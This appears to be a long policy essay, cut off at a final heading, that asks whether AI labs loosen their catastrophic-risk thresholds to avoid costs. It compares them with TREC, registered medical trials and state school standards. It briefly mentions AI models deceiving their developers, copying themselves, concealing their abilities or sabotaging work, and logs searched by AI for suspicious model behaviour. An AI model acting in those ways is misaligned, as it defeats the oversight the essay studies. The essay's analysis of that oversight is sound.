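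| Measure | Result for Mythos 5.2 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to match the plans without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | A large and growing benefit |
| Participants in the virus exercise who thought it impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 | A large benefit |
| Participants in the rare-earth exercise who thought the same | 14 of 16 | A large benefit |
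| Highest rating for feasibility | 3 out of 10 | Plans that probably wouldn't work |
| Graders' comments | Frequent failures of judgment, and poor estimates of how new an idea was | No substitute for a top specialist |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the teams about seven and a half times as fast, compared with about four times for Opus 5.5. These are guesses about work that nobody did, but if they are even roughly right, the new model helped much more than the one Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

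Anthropic's decision therefore depended on which measure it considered most important. The CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts, and a plan rated 3 out of 10 for feasibility is weak evidence that the model can do so. A threshold based on saving experts' time might well have led to the opposite decision. The teams also had problems with the software around the model, which may have made the model's help look less useful than it was.

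Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high a number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Feasibility ratings could stay at 3 for several models and then rise quickly once someone finds a way around the failures of judgment, much as the distances driven rose between DARPA's two desert races.

Anthropic applied a different burden of proof to each threshold. In September, it took doubt about CB-1 as a reason to treat Opus 5.5 as dangerous, but for CB-2 it accepted specific weaknesses as enough to rule the danger out. This is reasonable if those weaknesses would stop an attack, but no one has tested that directly. The broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 reduce the harm if Anthropic is wrong.

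### When the proxy tests saturate

Anthropic relies on experts partly because models now do so well on the older biology tests. Those tests were most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that can't answer questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build one. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since an attack also takes equipment, practical skill and many steps that the tests don't cover.

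Bayes' rule shows what happens to such a test as models improve:

new odds = old odds × P(score if dangerous) / P(score if harmless)

Suppose assessors think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous (odds of 0.25), and a dangerous model would score high on a virology test 95% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models score that high, a high score raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.95/0.10, or about 2.4, which is a 70% chance of danger. Once 90% of harmless models score that high, the same score raises the chance only to 21%. The test is then saturated, and the assessors need other evidence to judge whether the model is dangerous.

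The same thing happened outside biology. In February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold at the time, it said that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgment calls.

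When a test for dangerous capabilities is saturated, a company can replace it with a harder one, as benchmark organizers do. But if the company kept only the biology questions that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did with its own questions, each new model would start with a low score, which would look like evidence of safety. Comparing models with people, as Anthropic does in the RNA test, is better because the human result doesn't change with the models' performance.

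A company can also stop testing for the threshold and assume that its models have reached it. Anthropic has more or less done this for CB-1. It says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This works only while the company is willing to keep those safeguards on every model of similar ability.

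Otherwise the decision depends on expert judgment, which can catch problems that a multiple-choice test would miss, such as a plan that relies on an invented dose or a model that gives the same design whatever the question. But a score is easier to check, since another group can run the same test on the same model. To check an expert's judgment, that group would need other experts and the original expert's conversations with the model, which Anthropic can't safely publish if they contain detailed plans for biological weapons.

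## Whether company incentives affect the danger thresholds

The organizer of a chatbot contest had a success to announce when a program passed, but a company whose model reaches a danger threshold has extra work to do. It may have to build filters that turn away some paying customers, protect the model better against theft, and delay its next model. The plans for the AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees and models.

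If incentives distort these thresholds, we would expect companies to set them too high or test their models too gently, so that the models stay below them. The opposite happened at the Loebner Prize, whose first rules made the test easier to pass.

### Three explanations

Companies may set and move danger thresholds to avoid having to slow down when they reach them. Promising to act on a future danger requires no immediate sacrifice. Keeping the promise becomes harder when a model gets close to the threshold, and by then rivals are usually close too. The people who would lose out by keeping the promise can also rewrite it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation doesn't require bad faith. Employees who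 think their company is the responsible one can sincerely believe that slowing down would leave the field to somebody worse, though that belief also serves the company's interests.

Companies may instead revise thresholds because the early ones were poorly informed. They wrote the first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any model had the abilities those frameworks covered. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It writes that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that finds it is measuring the wrong thing should change the measure, even if the change also saves money. If this explanation is right, some revisions should place greater demands on the company, and outsiders who examine the reasons for revisions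 should find them sound.

The remaining possibility is that companies overstate what their models can do because they gain from sounding dangerous. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the value of a reputation for safety. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He says that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and he calls the whole process a "Race to the Top". A company that benefits from a reputation for safety could also be tempted to announce dangers early and loudly.

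### The changes from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, OpenAI followed late that year, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The table lists the main changes since then to what counts as dangerous or what a company must do about it, but not revisions that affected only procedures.

| Date | Before | After | Effect on the company | Release that followed | Would that model have met the old threshold? |
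|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 15, 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own needs stronger safeguards | It needs only further testing | Easier, though the same version added an AI research threshold | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later | Not known |
| Google DeepMind, February 4, 2025 | Nothing on models that deceive their developers | Covers deceptive models | Stricter | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 1 day later | No old threshold |
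| Anthropic, March 31, 2025 | No threshold for helping state weapons programs | Adds one | Stricter | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later | No old threshold |
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Tracks persuasion | Stops tracking it | Easier | o3, 1 day later | Not known |
| Anthropic, May 14, 2025 | Security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any working for a state | Easier | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | A security rule, not a capability threshold |
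| Google DeepMind, September 22, 2025 | Nothing on harmful manipulation | Adds a threshold | Stricter | Gemini 3 Pro, 57 days later | No old threshold |
| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Company plans, and separate advice for the industry | Easier | Claude Mythos Preview, in April | Possibly, for AI research |
| Anthropic, April 2, 2026 | AI fits two years of progress into one | The same, but explicitly not a doubling of researchers' productivity | Easier on one reading | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month | Not known |
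| Anthropic, May 26, 2026 | Earlier wording on advanced biological and chemical weapons | Model must replace scarce specialists | Probably easier | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 14 days later | Possibly |
| Anthropic, July 8, 2026 | Unclear whether AI that merely offsets a slowdown counts | It doesn't count | Easier on one reading | Models that Anthropic assessed as of July 15 | Possibly |

The October 2024 revision fits the learning explanation fairly well. Anthropic said it had set its self-copying threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and now thought the ability did not call for stronger safeguards at that level. It also admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Extending a deadline after missing it looks bad, but three days is a trivial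 delay, and a company intent on hiding its failures could have said nothing about it.

### Security rules before Claude Opus 4

The May 2025 change has the most awkward timing. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include a security standard that lists the thieves the company must be able to stop. On May 14 the company widened the exceptions to cover employees with sophisticated skills and employees controlled by a foreign state. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

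Anthropic's stated reason was that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the filters than because someone stole the model, which few employees would be able to do. The argument is plausible but incomplete, since a single employee who stole the model and posted it online would give everyone an unfiltered copy.

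Anthropic had revised the same policy six weeks earlier and could have made this argument then. The staff preparing Opus 4 may have realized that the old rule required protection the model didn't need, or that they couldn't meet the rule in time. We can't tell which without knowing whether Anthropic's security would have met the old rule on the day of the release.

### OpenAI's persuasion category and its clause on rivals

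OpenAI's original framework rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed the company to release a model rated medium or below. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when OpenAI stopped tracking that risk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI revised the framework right before releasing o3.

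The medium rating had not prevented any releases, so dropping the persuasion category saved OpenAI money only if o3 or a later model would have been rated high. No published rating under the old rules shows whether o3 would have been. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning.

Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion could easily fail the last criterion, because public opinion usually changes gradually. Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. Such a rule does not oblige a company to prepare for a danger that nobody knows how to test.

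Another clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is good evidence that competition affects OpenAI's rules, but it doesn't show that competition has lowered any threshold so far. The promise to announce any adjustment also suggests that OpenAI did not intend to match a careless rival quietly.

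The revision made some parts of the framework stricter. OpenAI added research categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version addresses misaligned models inside the company much better than the old one, which gave them a single sentence. But it also criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

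### What Google DeepMind added

Google DeepMind has mostly added risks to its safety framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* shows that the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research in May 2024. The next version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals its developers didn't intend, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

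In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, about five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two categories overlap a great deal, so the companies made opposite decisions about much the same danger. Both had access to the necessary research, so OpenAI's change is hard to explain as a result of something everyone in the field had learned.

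Google DeepMind also said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, which can exclude models as well as include them. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this and a higher security standard improvements, but describes the new governance section as thin. It notes that this was the only version the company released without a press release, though a company that wanted to profit from sounding dangerous would probably have issued one.

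### Anthropic's 2026 revisions

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). It then rewrote the policy, replacing the promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

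Anthropic argues that the danger depends on all developers together. If one stops and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its argument is serious, but it is about cost and competition, and any company in a race could make it. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

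People close to the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. It also admits that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks whether Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on that impression. If some employees joined because of the promise, the company benefited from it before withdrawing it. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

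The rewrite also removed a threshold that models were approaching. In 2025, the threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic hesitantly decided that Opus 4.6 was still below it, and two weeks later the new policy was in force, which instead described systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate "large, top-tier teams". However, crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to write a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the change saved it little immediate work.

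Anthropic then clarified the AI research threshold twice. Anthropic said in April that the changes did not significantly affect the policy's substance, though its changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The July version can be written as a formula:

threshold met if r ≥ 2 × max(e, f)

Here r is the current rate of progress, e is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and f is the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Suppose f is 10 points a year on some scale, e has fallen to 5, and AI keeps r at 12. AI has more than doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, but the model stays below the threshold because r is only 1.2 times f and would have to reach 20.

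Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the point at which AI progress starts to speed itself up, and a steady rate doesn't show that. This makes sense for predicting an explosion of progress, but less so for deciding how closely to watch AI systems that already do more than half of the work, as in the example.

The biology revision raises a similar question. In 2025 the threshold was substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Since May 2026 a model has had to replace scarce specialists to meet it. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it thought could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might therefore have met the 2025 threshold, although helping such attackers is not quite the same as helping a state program. Anthropic said the change tracks the threat better. This may be true, since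 a team that saves some time is less alarming than one that no longer needs a rare expert. But the change also made the threshold harder for the company's next model to meet.

### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's later decision on AI research is the best evidence against a simple version of the cost explanation. In August it had reported that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with the public statement, but few readers of the public version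 would have guessed that the number was so close to 2.

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's work differently and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unpublished evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so few outsiders can check. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial reason for removing it.

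On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Its policy allows this because the doubling can be either observed or expected. Anthropic could have waited for proof, so it chose the more cautious reading of its rule, whose wording it had narrowed four months earlier.

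By then, however, meeting the threshold required less of Anthropic than it once would have. The company must carry out logging, security research and outside review, but it can keep developing models without meeting its own recommendations for the industry. A company can be candid about crossing a threshold if it has already reduced what it must do afterwards. The February rewrite may therefore have mattered more than any change to the threshold's definition.

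Anthropic did make a larger sacrifice soon afterward. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on November 30 the company announced it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The policy didn't require the delay, so a weaker commitment did not lead to less caution in this case.

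### Safeguards added as a precaution in 2025

It is also hard to explain the decisions of 2025 as attempts to avoid costs. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent, without proof that they were needed. That August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections after the model reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological risks. No outsider could have proved that any of these models had crossed a threshold. A company that wanted only to avoid costs would have said that the evidence was inconclusive and left the filters off.

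The precautions put little burden on Anthropic, though. Filters against biological weapons interfere with a small part of what customers do. Anthropic had published a plan for the precautions in October 2024, so it had already done much of the work by May 2025. Unnecessary filters would also harm the company far less than a disaster would.

In these cases, companies give themselves little benefit of the doubt when the safeguards exist and are easy to apply, and more when the next step would slow down development. Anthropic treated the lower biology threshold as reached without proof that it had been. Reaching the AI research threshold originally had far more burdensome consequences, and Anthropic reworded that threshold in February, April and July of 2026. The difference could come from companies avoiding burdensome measures, but it could also arise because a biology threshold is easier to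 define than one based on the speed of progress. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

### Whether companies gain from sounding dangerous

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company wasn't obliged to restrict access. The announcement was also good advertising, because Anthropic was telling the public that it had built a model too powerful for most people to have.

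In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The alarm was therefore justified for exploiting flaws, but not clearly for finding them. If the trend held, other models would reach the same level around November, so the restriction could give defenders at most about half a year's start.

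On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Critics could say that the two months before this release gave Anthropic publicity but not enough time to make the repairs. But Anthropic sold less of its best model during those months, and it wouldn't have needed to build the safeguards if it had invented the danger. Safety and publicity could easily both have been motives, since the restriction was useful whether or not it helped sales.

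Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the November delay, which is some evidence that investors can reward caution. But they may have liked the implication that the next model was powerful, or been reacting to a weekend of rumors about a breakthrough against encryption or to Amodei's proposals for legislation in the same essay. One morning's price change isn't enough to tell which of these explains the rise.

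Anthropic's documents for investors count against this explanation. If sounding dangerous raised the company's value, its prospectus would be a good place to emphasize danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the original October filing was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and presented Anthropic as a normal company. METR also thought that the public risk report understated how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic disclosed the November 10 decision in an amended legal document, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A company seeking attention would be unlikely to release the news that way.

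A company can also emphasize danger when addressing software customers and play it down when addressing investors, although securities law gives it reasons to mention serious risks and avoid exaggeration in a prospectus. Still, there is less evidence that companies overstate capability than that they adjust their obligations. Epoch's review confirmed an important part of the claim about Mythos Preview, and the outside reviewer thought Anthropic had said too little about AI research.

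### Outside ratings and weak elicitation

Outsiders have mostly studied what the frameworks contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examined 12 companies' policies. All 12 described who was accountable and how the policy could change. Nine specified how often the company would test its models, eight gave conditions for halting development plans, and only seven covered elicitation (bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing). The counts show which topics the policies address, but don't measure how well the companies follow through.

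Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use at other companies. The low scores alone could mean that the field is young, but ignorance doesn't explain the gap between 35% and 52% nearly as well, because every company could read its rivals' frameworks. The companies must have thought those practices too expensive or not worth having.

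The missing rules on elicitation matter because weak testing can keep a model below a threshold without anyone changing a word of it. One basic technique missing from some of Anthropic's early tests was "best-of-N", in which a model tries a task several times and the tester keeps the best answer. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − 0.9^n

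The score is 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten. An attacker who can recognize a good answer can try ten times, so the second figure is closer to the real danger. However, the 65% assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that doesn't understand a task will often fail it the same way every time.

Anthropic's first policy gave some protection against weak testing by requiring the company to use 1% of its computing power for elicitation and to leave a safety margin, so that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The October 2024 version replaced both numbers with general requirements, such as matching the effort of a likely attacker. Anthropic said that fixed methods go out of date and that nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Both claims are reasonable, and one round of tests had not been designed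 to establish the margin. But outsiders can check whether a company used 1% of its computing power more easily than they can check whether it matched a likely attacker's effort.

### How far the older contests are a guide

Company danger thresholds most closely resemble contests in which the rule-maker also had an interest in the result. The Loebner committee wanted programs to have a chance, and OpenAI paid for a mathematics test on which it then evaluated its own models. An AI company assessing its own model has a stronger conflict of interest because it is organizer, sponsor and entrant at once. As in some earlier challenges, there are also no bridging runs, which score the same results under the old and new rules. NIST did score the same answers both ways when it changed the TREC question-answering track in 2006. Anthropic gives reasons for each new wording in its changelog but doesn't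 report how a particular model would fare under both versions.

Danger thresholds differ from the DARPA and Loebner contests in other ways. Everyone could see when a vehicle crossed DARPA's finish line, but no such event shows when a model becomes able to replace a weapons specialist, and a company that sets the threshold too high may learn of its mistake only after somebody has used the model. All of DARPA's entrants also drove the same course under the same rules, so a convenient change for one would have helped its rivals, whereas each AI company has its own thresholds. Low scores embarrassed DARPA and the Loebner committee, but a model that stays below a danger threshold embarrasses nobody, so nobody has much reason to ask whether the test was too hard to pass.

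The timing of the changes offers some suggestive evidence that companies change their rules to avoid costs. Of the five changes that the table dates to within two weeks of a release, four made things easier for the company, at least in part. The two that came more than seven weeks before a release both made the rules stricter.

The pattern could also be a coincidence, because these companies release models so often. If releases are scattered randomly through the year, the chance that one falls within d days of a policy change is

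P = 1 − exp(−n × d / 365)

where n is the number of releases a year. Anthropic announced new models on six dates in 2025. The chance that one would come within eight days of any given revision was therefore about 12%. Its policy has gone through eight revisions since 2023, and at that rate the chance that at least one would fall so close to a release is about 65%.

Employees also read a safety policy most closely when they are about to apply it to a new model, so that is when they notice rules that are ambiguous, useless or impossible to meet. We would therefore see revisions just before releases even if every one were an honest correction. Google DeepMind, for example, made its framework stricter one day before it released Gemini 2.0 Pro, but the timing does not prove that the company wanted to make its own work harder.

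## Rules that stop test-setters from adjusting a test in their own favor

If companies had to set their criteria before testing a model, nobody would need to guess their motives from the date of a revision. Medical researchers have worked under such a rule for about 25 years. Organizers of shared tasks have also used neutral scorers, secret answers and limits on publicity. Each safeguard prevents only one way of adjusting a test.

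### Neutral scorers and hidden answers

A neutral scorer has no system of its own in the test to favor. Voorhees describes NIST's role at TREC this way, and adds that the scorer also needs technical understanding. But a neutral scorer can still want the whole program to look successful. NIST didn't care which search system won, but it wanted to show that search had improved.

Hidden test data keep entrants from fitting their systems to the answers. TREC goes further by having assessors judge the documents only after the entries arrive, so nobody can leak the answers early. Voorhees argues that no single organization could build an equally good test set, because its set would be biased. A search company working alone would mostly judge documents that its own software had found. An AI company that writes its own danger tests may introduce a similar bias.

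Hidden answers protect a test less each time somebody uses the test. Suppose a program reads 87% of handwritten prescriptions correctly and is scored on a hidden test of 1,000. Chance alone moves its score by about 1.1 percentage points. If the entrant submits 20 equally good versions and reports the best score, that score will average about 89%. Versions of a real program share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but organizers still have good reason to limit submissions or use fresh data.

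Hiding the data does not stop an organizer from adjusting a test, because the organizer can see the questions and the scores. A company that writes, runs and scores a test of its own model's dangers has the same access. Somebody outside the company would have to hold the questions, as Epoch does with 50 of its mathematics problems.

### TREC's ban on advertising

TREC also limits what anyone can gain from a high score. Every organization that enters or wants access to the archive of results must sign an agreement. TREC bans the use of results in advertisements and in press releases to national or international media. Marketing leaflets and websites may mention a result if the claim is accurate, names the measure and refers to the full proceedings. Entrants may not compare themselves with another named team on an individual test. An organization that breaks the agreement can lose its place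 in future years.

The ban lets entrants run experiments that might lower their scores. In a separate statement, TREC explains that it is not a product test, because a company may submit a research prototype or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another. Few companies would do that if a rival could print the result in an advertisement. The ban may also reduce the pressure for easy tests. Entrants themselves asked for the shorter, more realistic topics that cut TREC's scores by about a third in 1995, although we can't tell whether they would have done so without the ban.

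Voorhees argues that cooperating increases the total gains, while competing can win somebody a larger share of them. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, give an example from a TREC track whose overview sorted the entries by method. Neural language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods. Researchers can use this ranking to decide what to try, which they can't do with a list of winning teams. Church and Kordoni contrast it with a shared task on machine reading whose organizers had asked for work on how well systems transfer to new material, but then led with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners.

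Church and Kordoni also report that participants appreciate the ban in principle but find the temptation to boast "difficult to resist". They don't count the violations, so we can't tell how well the ban works. TREC accepts no responsibility for claims that break the agreement. Reporters never signed it, and Information Today covered the event as a race in an article, writing that a winner would be "a player to watch".

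AI companies couldn't adopt the whole ban, since the public needs to know the results of danger tests. The rules on accuracy would suit them better. Such rules could require a company that announces a model is below a threshold to name the measure, link to the full report and give the statistical uncertainty.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The main outcome of a medical trial works like a pass criterion. If researchers measure ten things and choose the main one after seeing the results, they have effectively moved the pass mark. The chance that a useless treatment shows a significant benefit on at least one of k independent outcomes is

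P = 1 − 0.975^k

This is 2.5% for one outcome and 22% for ten. Outcomes in a real trial tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the 22%.

In 1997 Congress ordered a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers declare in advance which outcomes they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They included all 55 trials of a drug or supplement for heart disease that cost more than $500,000 a year and met their other criteria.

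| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This is the most direct evidence that registration made a difference.

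Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in successful trials. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the drop probably didn't come from comparing new drugs with good existing ones. Drug companies helped with 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more successes. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so earlier failures probably didn't go unpublished. Ordinary heart care also improved, and Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that this left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials.

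The drop in successful trials after 2000 isn't explained by the early trials having easier main outcomes. Many early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. But in a rough count of only the listed trials whose main outcome included deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterward. That drop is about as large as the one across all the trials.

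The dates are a bigger problem for the theory that registration caused the drop. Thirteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding by 1997, before the registry existed. Registration could have kept those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped their original plans. Very large trials also fail often. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 had a significant result in favor of the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show causation. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but nobody can tell from 55 trials how much.

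### School standards under pressure to pass more students

American schools are an example of the opposite situation, in which those who set the pass mark could move it. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, states had to show that their students were becoming "proficient" in reading and mathematics. Each state wrote its own test and chose the score that counted as proficient, so it could raise its pass rate by teaching better or by lowering the mark.

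*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) compared the states' pass marks for the US education department. It used NAEP, a national test given to a sample of students in each state, as a common scale. If 70% of a state's students pass the state test and 70% of its NAEP sample score at least 210, the state's pass mark is equivalent to 210 on NAEP. If two years later 80% pass and 80% of the sample score at least 200, the pass mark has fallen by ten points. NAEP didn't change between 2005 and 2007, so it served the same purpose as a bridging run.

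The table covers states that changed their tests so much in those two years that they said the old and new scores weren't comparable.

| Grade and subject | States with a changed test | Easier to pass | Harder to pass | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grade 8 reading | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
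| All cases | 58 | 26 | 12 | 20 |

If each of the 38 significant changes were equally likely to make the test easier or harder, 26 or more would make it easier only about 2% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence, because one state can appear in all four rows.

A state's passing mark can also seem to drop for innocent reasons. If teachers concentrate on what the state test covers, more students will pass it without doing any better on the national one. Of the 88 cases where states had not substantially changed their tests, 32 also showed a significant shift, which suggests that something like this happens. The share was higher for changed tests, at 38 of 58, so many of those shifts probably did come from the new tests.

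The pattern then reversed. Bandeira de Mello (2011), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, found 34 cases in which states changed a test between 2007 and 2009. The new test was harder to pass in 21 cases and easier in five. The law was still in force, so pressure to pass more students can't be the whole explanation. Over the full four years, 40 changed tests became easier to pass, 25 became harder, and 14 showed no significant difference.

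The school evidence suggests that people who are judged on pass rates and control the pass mark lower it more often than they raise it, though not in every period. AI companies would want to raise their danger thresholds, since they benefit when a model doesn't reach them. The department could place every state on the national test's scale, but AI companies have no common scale, because no independent test of biological or research ability covers all of their models each year.

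### What the laws require of a company's thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it uses outsiders to assess that risk. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a false statement about whether the company is following its framework.

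SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company chooses what to promise, so it can set a very high threshold and still comply. The 30-day window also allows it to explain a change after the model is on sale, and five of the revisions examined earlier came within two weeks of a release. A published justification is most useful when readers can check it against a result, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to assess a model under both the old and new wording.

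New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies don't have to sign it, but it gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs must do the following:

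- Define levels of risk that are measurable and based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached.
- Keep a record of how and why each version of its framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming an update.
- Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no evaluator.

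Requiring a company to describe the next level of danger before its model reaches it is one way to fix criteria in advance. "Measurable" could also be a demanding requirement, but a threshold such as "significantly help" has no number attached, so much depends on how strictly officials read the word "measurable".

In the EU, the European Commission can also overrule the company. Since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, even if the company thinks the model is below the threshold the company set. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power.

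### Outside evaluators and Anthropic's draft bill

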